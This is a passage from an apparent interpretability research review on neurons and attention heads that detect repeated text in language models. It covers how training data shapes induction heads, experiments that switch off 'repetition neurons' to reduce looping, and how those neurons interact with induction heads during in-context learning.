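Such a neuron could help the model set the probability of a copied token. Suppose half of all matches with earlier text are short, and copying the next token from the earlier text is correct 20% of the time. The other half are long, and copying is correct 98% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the two does best by giving the copied token a probability of 59% in every case. Counting only whether the copied token comes next, its average loss is 0.68 nats. A model that can distinguish them uses 20% and 98%, and its average loss is 0.30 nats. A neuron could therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.38 nats per matched token in this example. If 1% of all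 tokens were in long copies and another 1% in short matches, this would lower the overall loss by 0.0076 nats per token.

The neuron's actual contribution would be smaller, because GPT-2's head 5.1 already distinguishes one matching token from two. But a neuron could still combine signals from several heads, and researchers have found neurons in language models that adjust the model's confidence.

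A neuron could also help predict where a quotation ends. If the model gives the next copied token a probability of 98%, 2% is left for all other tokens. If the quotation has ended and the reply starts with "Does", a token that would otherwise have had a probability of 5% now has 0.1%, which adds 3.9 nats to the loss. This happens once per quotation and cancels the reduction in loss from between one and two copied tokens. It matters little for a quotation of 100 tokens, but a lot for one of five. A neuron that is active only when the text is a copy and the original post has just ended would avoid much of this added loss.

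The third possibility is that the neuron marks quoted text for later layers. In a forum reply, "I" refers to one person inside the quotation and another after it. Later layers could use the mark to tell the two people apart, even if the neuron did not help with copying. This benefit is the hardest to measure, and there is no direct evidence for it in neurons that detect repetition.

Models also have other ways to recognize a quotation. On Neuronpedia, one label for an SAE feature from the layer 6 MLP of GPT-2 small describes phrases that introduce another forum user's words. A second label for the same feature mentions "Posted", especially after "Originally". Neither label has a score. If the labels are right, the feature can detect that a quotation is coming before any words match. A neuron that detects repetition would then be most useful where a copy isn't introduced this way, as with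 a pull quote or a chorus.

### How much text repeats

The 31.7% in HAPAX directly measures repetition, because a token that completes an earlier pair has a match length of at least 2. The models process the Pile in windows of 2,048 tokens, and longer windows are more likely to contain a repeated pair. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that more than 95% of web-text windows of 16 tokens or fewer contain no repeated pair. At 1,024 tokens, windows without one are very rare, if they exist at all.

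Longer repeats are scarcer, and data filters give the best clue to how common they are. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested a filter that drops any page where runs of five to ten words recur too often. Repeated five-word runs could make up at most 10% of a page's characters, and the limit fell to 5% for ten-word runs. When applied to a large collection of web pages, the filter dropped pages holding 10.92% of the tokens.

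This gives rough bounds on how much of the collection is in repeated runs. The share is at least 0.5%, because each dropped page had at least 5% of its characters in such runs. It could be as high as about 20% if the dropped pages consisted entirely of repeats and the remaining pages were all at the 10% limit. The illustrative figure of 1% is within this range, but the range covers every kind of repeated run, including menus and product lists, and quotations may be only a small part of that text.

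The filters themselves also change what a model learns from. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) removes pages with excessive repetition because they may cause "pathological behavior" in the finished model. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the limits that many such filters follow. One of them applies to ten-word runs that occur more than once, which may make up at most 10% of all the ten-word runs on a page. A page of 1,000 words has 991 of these runs. If the only repeat is a quotation of $L$ words, the page passes when

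$$\frac{2(L - 9)}{991} \le 0.10$$

so the quotation can be up to 58 words long. The four-message email thread would fail badly, because about 90% of it consists of passages that occur more than once.

Some collections are more lenient. *The German Commons* (2025) sets the limit for ten-word runs at 37%, which would allow a quotation of about 190 words. Newer pipelines still filter for repetition. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was applied to a 2025 web crawl and also removes paragraphs that largely duplicate text it has already processed. This may delete some quoted paragraphs while leaving the replies.

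Filtering therefore removes the long threads where a neuron that detects repeated passages would be most useful, but leaves many pages with one or two short quotations. If quotations were the main reason models develop these neurons, models trained on strictly filtered text should have fewer of them than models trained on less filtered text. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, but that figure doesn't measure how often text repeats within a context window. A duplicate is normally in a different context window from the original, so the model can't look back at the first copy. Duplicates encourage memorization, which can also make text easy to predict.

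No known study gives the share of a large training collection that consists of quoted posts, repeated emails or pull quotes. This figure can't be calculated from the share of forum pages and emails, because many posts quote nothing and many emails appear without the rest of their thread.

### Which training data makes induction heads form

Experiments on training data have mostly studied induction heads. Their results are relevant to neurons that detect repeated text because these neurons probably depend on induction heads for input, and because the same training pressure could produce both.

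Aoyama and colleagues trained small two-layer models on text in which they controlled frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. If we count words and ignore capitals, the forum example shows why quotations could be important.

| Text | Frequency | Reliability |
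|---|---|---|
| The post and the reply, without the quotation | 2 of 17 (0.12) | 0 of 2 (0) |
| The post, the quotation and the reply | 14 of 29 (0.48) | 11 of 14 (0.79) |

Without the quotation, the only repeated word is "the", and a different word follows it each time. The quotation adds many repeated words, almost all of them predictable.

In the experiments, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, even when 90% of tokens were repeats. From 60 trained models, the researchers estimated the reliability needed at each frequency:

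$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

By this formula, the thread with the quotation needs about 0.21 at its frequency and has 0.79. Without the quotation, it would need 0.35 and has 0. The formula describes whole training sets of partly artificial text in windows of 64 tokens, so it can't be used to predict the effect of one thread. But it does suggest that models learn induction poorly from scattered repeats of common words and well from even a modest amount of exact copying.

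The number of repeats also mattered in ordinary text. Aoyama and colleagues selected windows so that a set proportion contained a repeated pair. More repeats led to stronger induction heads but did not change when the heads began to form. When only 30% of windows contained a repeat, no induction heads formed.

None of this identifies quotations as the source. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) come closer in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which traces induction heads to particular training samples. They estimated how much each sample contributed to the heads in four small Pythia models, then retrained the models with the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) removed or duplicated. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

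The most influential samples were mainly repetitive XML, LaTeX and code, along with database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers had a language model extract patterns from 2,000 top samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the four models' induction scores by between 10% and 16%, so repetitive structure was apparently enough, even without quotations.

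This counts against the narrow version of the hypothesis, though not decisively. The estimates come from samples in the Pile, which contains a lot of code and technical writing, and a collection dominated by forum pages might give a different list. The heads also formed when training left out 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally emerge. The data that teaches a model to copy is spread so widely that no single source is likely to be essential.

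In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a model with three million parameters, giving more or less weight to the individual tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. More weight made the circuit form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented it. HAPAX had a similar effect in a much larger model. Only one of its 128 heads ever gave more than 80% of its attention to the token after an earlier match, compared with 12 in the normal model.

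Copying can also benefit from text that isn't an exact repeat. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average. The researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text.

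In one version they left pairs ending in the same two tokens untouched, so the exact repeats survived. Accuracy on a copying task still fell by 82% on average. This experiment damaged an ability the models already had, so it doesn't show what they would have learned from scratch. But the result makes it risky to assume that a detector of exact repeats formed because of exact repeats.

### Induction heads on ordinary text

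*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that classic induction takes up less than 2% of the attention on prose, a smaller share than might be expected if copying is so valuable.

If 1% of tokens are copies, a head that attends to earlier text only on those tokens uses little attention overall, but it might reduce the loss by almost 3 nats on each one. Adler and colleagues compared each head's output with a prediction based on averages. When they ranked heads by the average size of the difference, heads already known for learning from the context clustered at the top. This measure captures unusual activity in a head, but not how much the head improves the model's predictions.

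The 31.7% figure from HAPAX doesn't prove that induction is essential for predicting nearly a third of all tokens. If it were, induction would probably take up more than 2% of the attention. Most of those tokens probably complete common pairs that the model can predict from its general knowledge of English. The large improvements in prediction would come from a much smaller set of tokens, such as those in quotations, repeated names and code.

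Adler and colleagues also found a sign that these savings matter during training. In early versions of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they could replace every head's output with its average behavior without raising the loss on real text. This stopped working at about the time induction appeared. From then on, the models depended on attention that responds to the context, although induction may be only one of the reasons.

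### What top examples can't show

A neuron's top dataset examples only show where it is most active in one collection of text, so a neuron whose top examples are mostly quoted forum threads may not have formed because of them. If forum threads contain the longest exact repeats in that collection, they will be the top examples for any neuron that responds to long repeats, even one that formed because of XML. In a collection of song lyrics, the same neuron's top examples would be choruses.

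The top examples for neuron 1168 have the same limitation. Its preference for occasional key terms would fit a role in helping the model follow a topic, but *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* explains the preference by the distance between copies, without mentioning usefulness.

A neuron might respond to repetition even if that response was never useful. Şahin and colleagues took a model with random weights and gave it the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which included information about each position's previous token. Some of the random model's later heads, though untrained, then attended slightly more to the token after an earlier match, with the highest score rising from 0.076 to 0.122. Among thousands of neurons, some will likewise have input weights that happen to align with a repetition signal. A weak response can therefore arise by chance, but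 a strong and specific one probably developed because it was useful during training.

### A training run without quotations

The best test would be to train a model on text without quotations and look for the neurons. No known study has done this. HAPAX is the closest, but its training text still includes every quotation, and the published analysis focuses on attention heads.

To distinguish between the two versions of the hypothesis, researchers could train a small model on several versions of the same collection, each with different text removed, and repeat each run from several random starting points. They would then count the neurons in each model that pass the shuffled-copy test and whose activation rises with match length.

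| Text removed | If quotations matter most | If any repetition will do |
|---|---|---|
| Later copies of quoted posts, emails and pull quotes | Far fewer neurons | Little change |
| Repeated code and markup | Little change | Little change |
| All long repeats | Far fewer neurons | Far fewer neurons |
| The same amount of unrepeated text | Little change | Little change |

If the neurons still formed after all long repeats were removed from the training data, that would be evidence against both versions of the explanation. Keeping the quotations but ignoring the loss on them would not be a good substitute for removing them, because the model could still use them to predict other tokens.

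It would take less work to start by testing the HAPAX models, whose checkpoints are public. HAPAX training removes the reward for continuing a copy but still scores the first word after a quotation, so detecting a copy in progress remains useful. The model can then make the copied word less likely, as six of its top ten heads do. It might therefore have many neurons that detect repeated passages and have output weights that suppress copying.

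Researchers could also trace a neuron directly to its training data. Chen, Luo and Pan describe how to apply their method to both neurons and heads, although their retraining experiments cover only heads. Applying it to neuron 7 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small would require GPT-2's original training data, which OpenAI did not release. A similar neuron in a Pythia model would be easier to trace, because the training text and its order are public. If the most influential samples were forum threads, that would be the first real evidence for the narrow version, and retraining the model without them could test it.

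## Do the neurons that respond to repetition also cause it?

Neurons that help a model copy quotations could also be one reason language models get stuck in loops. Each token a model writes joins its context, so an accidental repeat can look like the start of a quotation. If some neurons then make the rest of the copy more likely, the model repeats the whole passage, the match with the earlier text gets longer, and the neurons become even more active.

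To find out whether these neurons cause repetition, researchers have to change their activations and see whether the model still loops. Recording the activations isn't enough, because a neuron that is active during a loop may be causing the copying, suppressing it or doing neither.

### Scoring neurons on loops

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui recorded activations and then changed them, in three English models and one Japanese model.

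| Model | Layers | Neurons | Top 0.5% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 294,912 | 1,475 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 327,680 | 1,638 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 229,376 | 1,147 |
| LLM-jp-3-1.8B (Japanese) | 24 | 172,032 | 860 |

They had each model pick its first ten tokens at random and then use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and often leads to loops. From each model they kept 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens occurred three times, equally spaced, within 100 tokens. One text from Gemma-2B describes a baker who has been using the same flour, water, method, oven and technique, and then repeats "the same everything" again and again.

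The repetition begins, by their definition, where the repeated sequence starts for the second time. A neuron's score is its average activation over the 30 tokens from that point on, minus its average over the 30 tokens before, across all 1,000 texts:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$$

Suppose we use a single text and a window of five tokens. A neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.2 before the repetition begins, which average 0.1. Afterwards it has activations of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 0.9. Its score is the difference, 0.8. The neurons with the highest scores are called repetition neurons, and the researcher chooses how many to include.

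The score ignores how much a neuron varies on ordinary text. A neuron that rises from 5.0 to 5.8 also scores 0.8, even if its activation often moves by several units from one token to the next. Cohen's d, which Slonski used, would rank such a neuron much lower because it divides the difference by the standard deviation.

### Rising activation and two peaks

Only a few neurons in each model had high scores. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons respond to recurring tokens. That is plausible, but several things increase together in a loop. Match length goes from 1 at the first repeated token to 30 at the last one in the window. If the repeated phrase is short, the number of earlier copies grows too, and the model becomes more certain of the next token. The rising activations don't show which of these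 the neurons respond to.

In all four models, the top 0.5% of neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the repeating pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model copy it. They infer this from the neurons' locations and list the difference between the two groups as an open question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, nevertheless present these roles as a finding of that research, although *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* had already reported conflicting results.

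The score might exaggerate the last-layer peak. If activations in that layer are generally larger, the differences between them will be too, and more of the top neurons will come from that layer. The pattern also changes with model size. In the larger Gemma-7B, the top neurons are mainly in the last layer.

Hiraoka and Inui also compared the neurons' locations in the English models with those of induction heads and what they call self-finding heads, which behave like duplicate-token heads. In Gemma-2B, both neuron peaks coincide with peaks in induction heads, and one also coincides with a peak in self-finding heads. But induction heads are most numerous in layer 14 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA, the neurons line up poorly with induction heads, though some of the neurons' earlier peaks match those of self-finding heads.

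An attention head's closeness to a neuron is weak evidence that it supplies the neuron's input, because that input can come from heads many layers earlier. In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so a neuron can't get input from heads in its own layer.

### Switching the neurons off

To test whether the neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts from each model and had the model write them again, with the repetition neurons set to zero from the point where the repetition had begun. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%. In Gemma-2B, choosing the neurons with a window of 10 or 15 tokens instead of 30 reduced it by up to 35%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced looping less.

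One of the Gemma-2B texts lists things a reader might love about a home, including "The garage? The driveway?", and then repeats "The driveway?" over and over. When the top 600 repetition neurons were set to zero, the model stopped after the first "driveway" and continued with a normal sentence about the reader's home. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that some neurons copy the template "The ___?" and others copy the word "driveway". One example can't establish this, but such a division could explain why the model stopped listing things as well as repeating "driveway".

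The comparison with random neurons matters because, under greedy decoding, any change to the model that alters one token can also alter the text that follows and end a loop by chance. Changing random neurons shows how often this happens. Changing the repetition neurons stopped more loops, so at least some of them probably help to sustain loops.

Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. This figure includes loops that also stopped when random neurons were zeroed, so it is too high as an estimate of the effect specific to repetition neurons. It could also be too low, because other neurons may take over when these are zeroed. The effect of zeroing them varies with model size, and was smaller in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B.

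### Switching them on

For the opposite test, Hiraoka and Inui used 100 non-looping texts per model. From the 51st token onwards, they added 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron. More texts looped when they boosted more of these neurons, and the effect was larger than when they boosted random neurons.

In one example, Gemma-2B is writing about kitchen sink drains. It has just said that stainless steel sinks are durable and easy to clean, and has begun a new sentence with "The". After the intervention, it finishes this sentence exactly as it did without it. The original output then continued with "It is also very durable", but now the model copies its earlier sentence about stainless steel sinks word for word and starts to loop.

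Hiraoka and Inui point out that the model copied text from before the intervention, instead of getting stuck on whatever token came next. We would expect this from neurons that encourage copying. But the text was already close to repeating itself. Even without the intervention, the model had twice described a steel drain as "a great way to add a touch of class to your kitchen". The neurons may only have triggered a loop that was about to start.

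Activating random neurons also produced many loops, which weakens the causal claim. If disturbing a model often makes it loop, then a loop after an intervention doesn't show that the chosen neurons are involved in copying. Hiraoka and Inui accept that unstable internal states also contribute to repetition.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) describe repetition as a fallback for models that are uncertain how to continue. As uncertainty increases within a text, models shift from making up facts to producing degenerate text and finally to repeating themselves. Adding 1.0 to hundreds of neurons may leave a model with so little usable information that it falls back on repetition.

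Activating the repetition neurons damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Hiraoka and Inui measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Perplexity rose above 100 in Gemma-2B with 500 repetition neurons activated, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B with 800. For comparison, GPT-2 scores 18.34 on the same text. Part of the extra looping could therefore come from extra damage. A better control would be to raise the activations of random neurons until perplexity was equally bad, and then compare the number of loops.

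Gated models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B add another complication, because Hiraoka and Inui measure and change a neuron's activation before it is multiplied by a second factor. When that factor is negative, adding 1.0 to the activation makes the neuron subtract more of its output vector. Some of the neurons they "activated" may therefore have pushed the model away from what those neurons normally promote.

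The experiment that set the neurons to zero is better evidence than the one that activated them. Disturbing a model tends to produce loops, so general damage is unlikely to explain a drop in loops. The drop suggests that the neurons contribute to many loops. The second experiment adds only that activating these neurons can produce more loops than activating random ones.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

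The term "repetition neurons" comes from slightly earlier work on translation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, studied LLaMA2-7B, which sometimes repeats a phrase until the end of its translation. They selected neurons based on effect on the output rather than activation.

They used integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value $a$ and adds up the effect on a probability. Here $f$ is the probability that the model repeats the phrase:

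$$\text{score} = a \int_0^1 f'(\alpha a)\, d\alpha = f(a) - f(0)$$

For a single neuron, the sum is the probability at the neuron's normal activation minus the probability at zero activation. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3.

A neuron might score highly because it promotes the particular phrase, whether or not the phrase is a repeat. To exclude such neurons, Wang and colleagues also scored each neuron on the model's first use of the phrase. They took the top 300 neurons by each score, removed any on both lists, and kept the five remaining neurons with the highest repetition scores. Hiraoka and Inui's method does not include this step.

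Setting the five neurons to zero lowered the rate of looping in Chinese-to-English translation by only 8.57%, from about 35 to 32 translations in 10,000. The researchers then zeroed only the neurons that their method had found in all four translation directions, and this reduced looping more.

| Translation | Looping per 10,000, before | Looping per 10,000, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 18 | 11 | −39% |
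| English to German | 141 | 102 | −28% |
| Chinese to English | 35 | 26 | −26% |
| English to Chinese | 146 | 118 | −19% |

Translation quality changed by less than 1% on the standard BLEU measure. Loops are so rare here that a few texts can change the percentages a lot, and the main results include no comparison with random neurons. Still, two independent groups using different models and methods found that zeroing selected neurons stops some loops but not most.

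The most careful test so far used the Gemma 4 models, which often loop when writing long lists of facts. The smallest, E2B, began a list of the 88 constellations well but gave "Volans" for each of the last 41. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by a quick estimate of their effect on the loop, then permanently changed the neurons' output weights and had the edited models write complete answers.

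In E2B, setting the three strongest neurons in layer 10 to zero cut the number of loops in 128 answers from 13 to 4. In those four, the model still got stuck on a constellation, so other neurons were enough to sustain the loop. Reversing the output of one neuron, number 3513, so that it subtracted the vector it would normally add, removed all 13 loops.

That result did not hold up well with new prompts and random seeds. On 96 new answers, the edit stopped five loops but caused three, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. Fewer answers ended naturally with the edit (81) than without it (90).

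Other edits did better on new answers. The table leaves out a fourth model, in which the researchers edited larger components instead of single neurons.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 new answers |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 13 → 3 |

Lazaridis and colleagues compared their main edits with five random edits of the same size, type and layer. Editing the three neurons in E4B outperformed all five random edits, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. The edits to E2B and 31B did so in only one of these two modes. All the loops came from four prompts that paraphrased ones the researchers had used to choose the neurons. Once they allowed for the small number of prompts, each model's individual result was compatible with no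 effect.

The rankings were also unstable. When E4B looped several times on the same prompt, the lists of its top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% on average. Intervening on three neurons can therefore be useful even if they are not uniquely responsible for loops.

### A neuron that works against the copy

A neuron that responds to repetition can also make the model less confident in its predictions of the copied text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 small 100 passages of web text, each 100 tokens long and followed by an exact copy. The last-layer neurons whose activations changed most during the copy were entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence.

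Neuron 2378 in that layer had the largest effect. When the researchers capped its activation at its average in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so the neuron normally makes the model less confident. This makes predictions slightly worse when the copy continues but much better when it ends unexpectedly.

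The neuron does this without favouring any particular token. It lengthens the residual stream in directions that hardly affect the output. LayerNorm then shrinks the whole vector, including the parts that do affect the output. If two tokens have scores of 6 and 2, the first gets 98% of the probability they share. If LayerNorm halves the scores to 3 and 1, the first gets 88% and is still the more likely token.

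Hiraoka and Inui's score would count such a neuron as a repetition neuron. Zeroing it would stop few loops, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token regardless of the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Gemma-2B. These could make up part of that model's last-layer peak, but nobody appears to have checked.

This experiment is also closer to the forum example than any loop is, because each passage appears only twice and the model didn't write it. It shows that individual neurons respond during a long exact copy. But it has no shuffled copy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they respond to the passage, to its repeated words or to the model's certainty.

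### What a score based on loops selects

Three equally spaced copies of ten tokens fit within 100 tokens only if each starts at most 45 tokens after the previous one. The score therefore covers repeats at close range, with match lengths of up to 30. A neuron like GPT-2's 1168, which needs a single copy more than 40 tokens back, would score very low. The score also would not distinguish a neuron whose activation levels off after a few matching tokens from one whose activation keeps rising through a 200-token quotation.

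The score also combines texts that repeat long phrases with texts that repeat short ones. If the repeated phrase is 40 tokens long, the 30-token window contains only part of the second copy, which resembles the beginning of a quotation. If the phrase is "The driveway?", the window contains about ten copies. Hiraoka and Inui did not separate texts by phrase length, and they ask whether doing so would reveal different behaviour. The better results with shorter windows hint that it might.

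The text before the loop already contains repetition, so it is a poor baseline. The list of things to love about a home repeats "The" and "?" many times before it reaches the driveway, and the baker's sentences all begin alike. A neuron that detects repeated words would already be active there, so its score would be lower than in a comparison with varied prose. A neuron that responds to dull or predictable text could still score highly, because a loop is both. A memorised speech would again be a useful control, because it is predictable even when the text contains no earlier copy of it.

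Identical loops can arise in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had Pythia-1.4B continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of the continuations looped. They then gave the model each repeated sequence twice as a prompt, which made it produce the same loop. The model's confidence was high from the first cycle when the loop had arisen on its own, but it started low and became high after about two cycles when the prompt supplied the copies.

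The attention heads differed too. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 favoured the repeated tokens in both cases, head 8.12 did so strongly only in spontaneous loops, and head 10.2 only when the copies came from the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts for spontaneous loops were chosen for producing loops, while the prompts containing copies left out the earlier text. Mahaut and Franzon also didn't measure neurons. But their results are a good reason not to assume that neurons identified from a model's own loops will respond the same way to a passage repeated in the prompt.

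### The loops that remain

Hiraoka and Inui leave open what causes the roughly 70% of loops that the neurons they identified don't explain. One possibility is that a model loops because it can't find a better way to continue. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen without any mechanism for copying.

Suppose that, at a certain point in the training data, a writer makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier step 30% of the time. There are five possible ways forward, and only one is right in each case. A model that can't tell them apart gives each a probability of 14%, and gives going back 30%. With greedy decoding, the model therefore goes back every time it reaches this point.

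Real models show signs of this. On competition mathematics problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on. In one case, Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the smaller model's text up to the start of its final loop. QwQ-32B continued without looping and made substantial progress on the problem.

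They also note that a model becomes more confident in a repetition the longer it lasts, which can strengthen a loop that began for another reason. Repetition neurons could contribute at this stage. Zeroing them at different points would test this. If the neurons only strengthen existing loops, zeroing them before the first repeat should prevent few loops, and zeroing them after the second or third copy should end many.

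## How do these neurons work together with the attention heads that copy?

A repetition neuron gets all its information about earlier text from attention heads, and switching off either can reduce looping. The main study of the two together is *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui. They switched off neurons and induction heads, first separately and then together, and measured the effect on looping and on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

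An edit that stops a model from looping may also stop it from following examples in its prompt, because a prompt with ten examples in the same format is itself repetitive.

### Ten examples and a hidden pattern

Each prompt contained ten labelled sequences, such as "N Y N Y: Foo" and "N M Y C: Bar", followed by a new sequence for the model to label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. Doan and colleagues adapted their five tasks from Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

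| Task | Pattern ("Foo") | No pattern ("Bar") |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | X H X H | Z E W F |
| Recursion | V D D D | N O W T |
| Centre-embedding | X B V B X | L Q I F P |
| Word pairs 1 | grape shark (fruit, animal) | onion cello |
| Word pairs 2 | pumpkin scooter (vegetable, vehicle) | peach pilot |

The main model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. The researchers chose neurons by how much their activation rose in loops, and heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so neither choice depended on the five tasks. They then set 250 repetition neurons to zero in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. In a separate test, they switched off the top 3% of induction heads (31 heads).

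The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points. Recall here is the share of patterned inputs that the model correctly labels "Foo".

| Task | Early neurons | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| Recursion | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Centre-embedding | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Word pairs 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
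| Word pairs 2 | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

Doan and colleagues report these drops as percentages, but the figures are percentage points, because each is the new recall minus the original. If recall started at 95%, a drop of 68 points would leave 27%, a relative fall of 72%. They also give 60% as the largest drop from late neurons, although their results include the 68-point drop for centre-embedding.

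The text attributes the drops of about 75 to 77 points to removing "three or more" heads, but this is probably another slip, because the figures match the removal of 3% of heads. Removing 1%, or about ten heads, changed recall on patterned letter sequences by at most 5 points, so removing three heads can't be enough to cause those drops.

### Recognising the pattern or preferring a label

Removing ten heads lowered recall by 38 to 47 points on unpatterned letter sequences, but not on patterned ones. Removing 31 heads raised recall on unpatterned sequences by 15 to 38 points, while recall on patterned ones collapsed. The edits therefore seem to change which label the model prefers, as well as how well it tells the sequences apart. A model that always answered "Bar", the label for unpatterned sequences, would get 0% recall on patterned sequences and 100% on unpatterned ones.

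The letter tasks have equal numbers of patterned and unpatterned sequences, so the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is the average of the two changes in recall.

| Task | 10 induction heads removed | 31 induction heads removed | 31 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −23 | −31 | −4 |
| Recursion | −23 | −29 | −4 |
| Centre-embedding | −16 | −19 | −1 |

Induction heads clearly matter for these tasks, but most of the damage comes from the first ten heads. The collapse that Doan and colleagues describe between 1% and 3% is mainly a switch from one preferred label to the other.

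Crosbie and Shutova had measured accuracy directly in a similar model, Llama-3-8B, after replacing the heads' outputs with averages. On their version of the repetition task, accuracy with ten examples fell from 91.3% to 59.7% without the top 1% of induction heads, and to 51.5% without the top 3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the same numbers of random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 85.9% and 79.7%.

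They also left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3% and 58.7%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads entirely, so most of the heads' contribution to the task comes from this induction pattern.

On other tasks, induction heads may matter less than they seem to. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads in 12 models with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. The two groups hardly overlap, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, accuracy on 19 language tasks fell about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models with over a billion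 parameters. Letter patterns may depend more on induction than those tasks do, but some of the 31 heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B could matter because they also represent the task.

The role of the late neurons is even less certain. Switching them off improved recall on unpatterned inputs, so part of their effect is probably the same shift towards "Bar". The researchers selected these neurons on loops, but they also affect the word tasks, where a pair like "grape shark" contains no repeated word. They must therefore do something broader than detect repeated text, such as help the model settle on the answer that the examples support. Doan and colleagues did not report activations on the tasks, so we don't know whether the neurons are more active on "X H X H" than on "Z E W F".

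### Do the heads come first?

Doan and colleagues propose a cascade in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. Their main evidence is an experiment that removed the 31 heads and the 250 late neurons together. Recall on patterned inputs fell by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks, with a largest drop of 96 points. Removing both also did the most damage to performance on patterned inputs in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

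Removing the neurons as well as the heads does extra damage, which means that the neurons get some information elsewhere, perhaps from the other 993 heads, or that the heads can affect the output without the neurons. In a strict cascade, everything the heads detected would reach the output through these neurons, and the neurons would have no other source of information. Removing the heads would then make the neurons useless, so removing the neurons too would change nothing.

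The heads and neurons could still form a looser cascade, or they could contribute separately. Suppose the model's total support for "Foo" is 10. If they contribute separately, the 31 heads add 6 and the 250 neurons add 4. In the cascade, the 31 heads supply 60% of a signal, and the 250 neurons pass on 40% of any signal present.

| Removed | Separate contributions | Loose cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
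| The heads | 4 | 4 |
| The neurons | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 2.4 |

The two differ only in the last row, and recall probably wouldn't reveal the difference. If the model needs a support of 5 to answer "Foo", both 0 and 2.4 are too low. Olsson and colleagues also point out that the effects of removing heads aren't additive. An MLP mechanism might use two heads and still work reasonably well with one.

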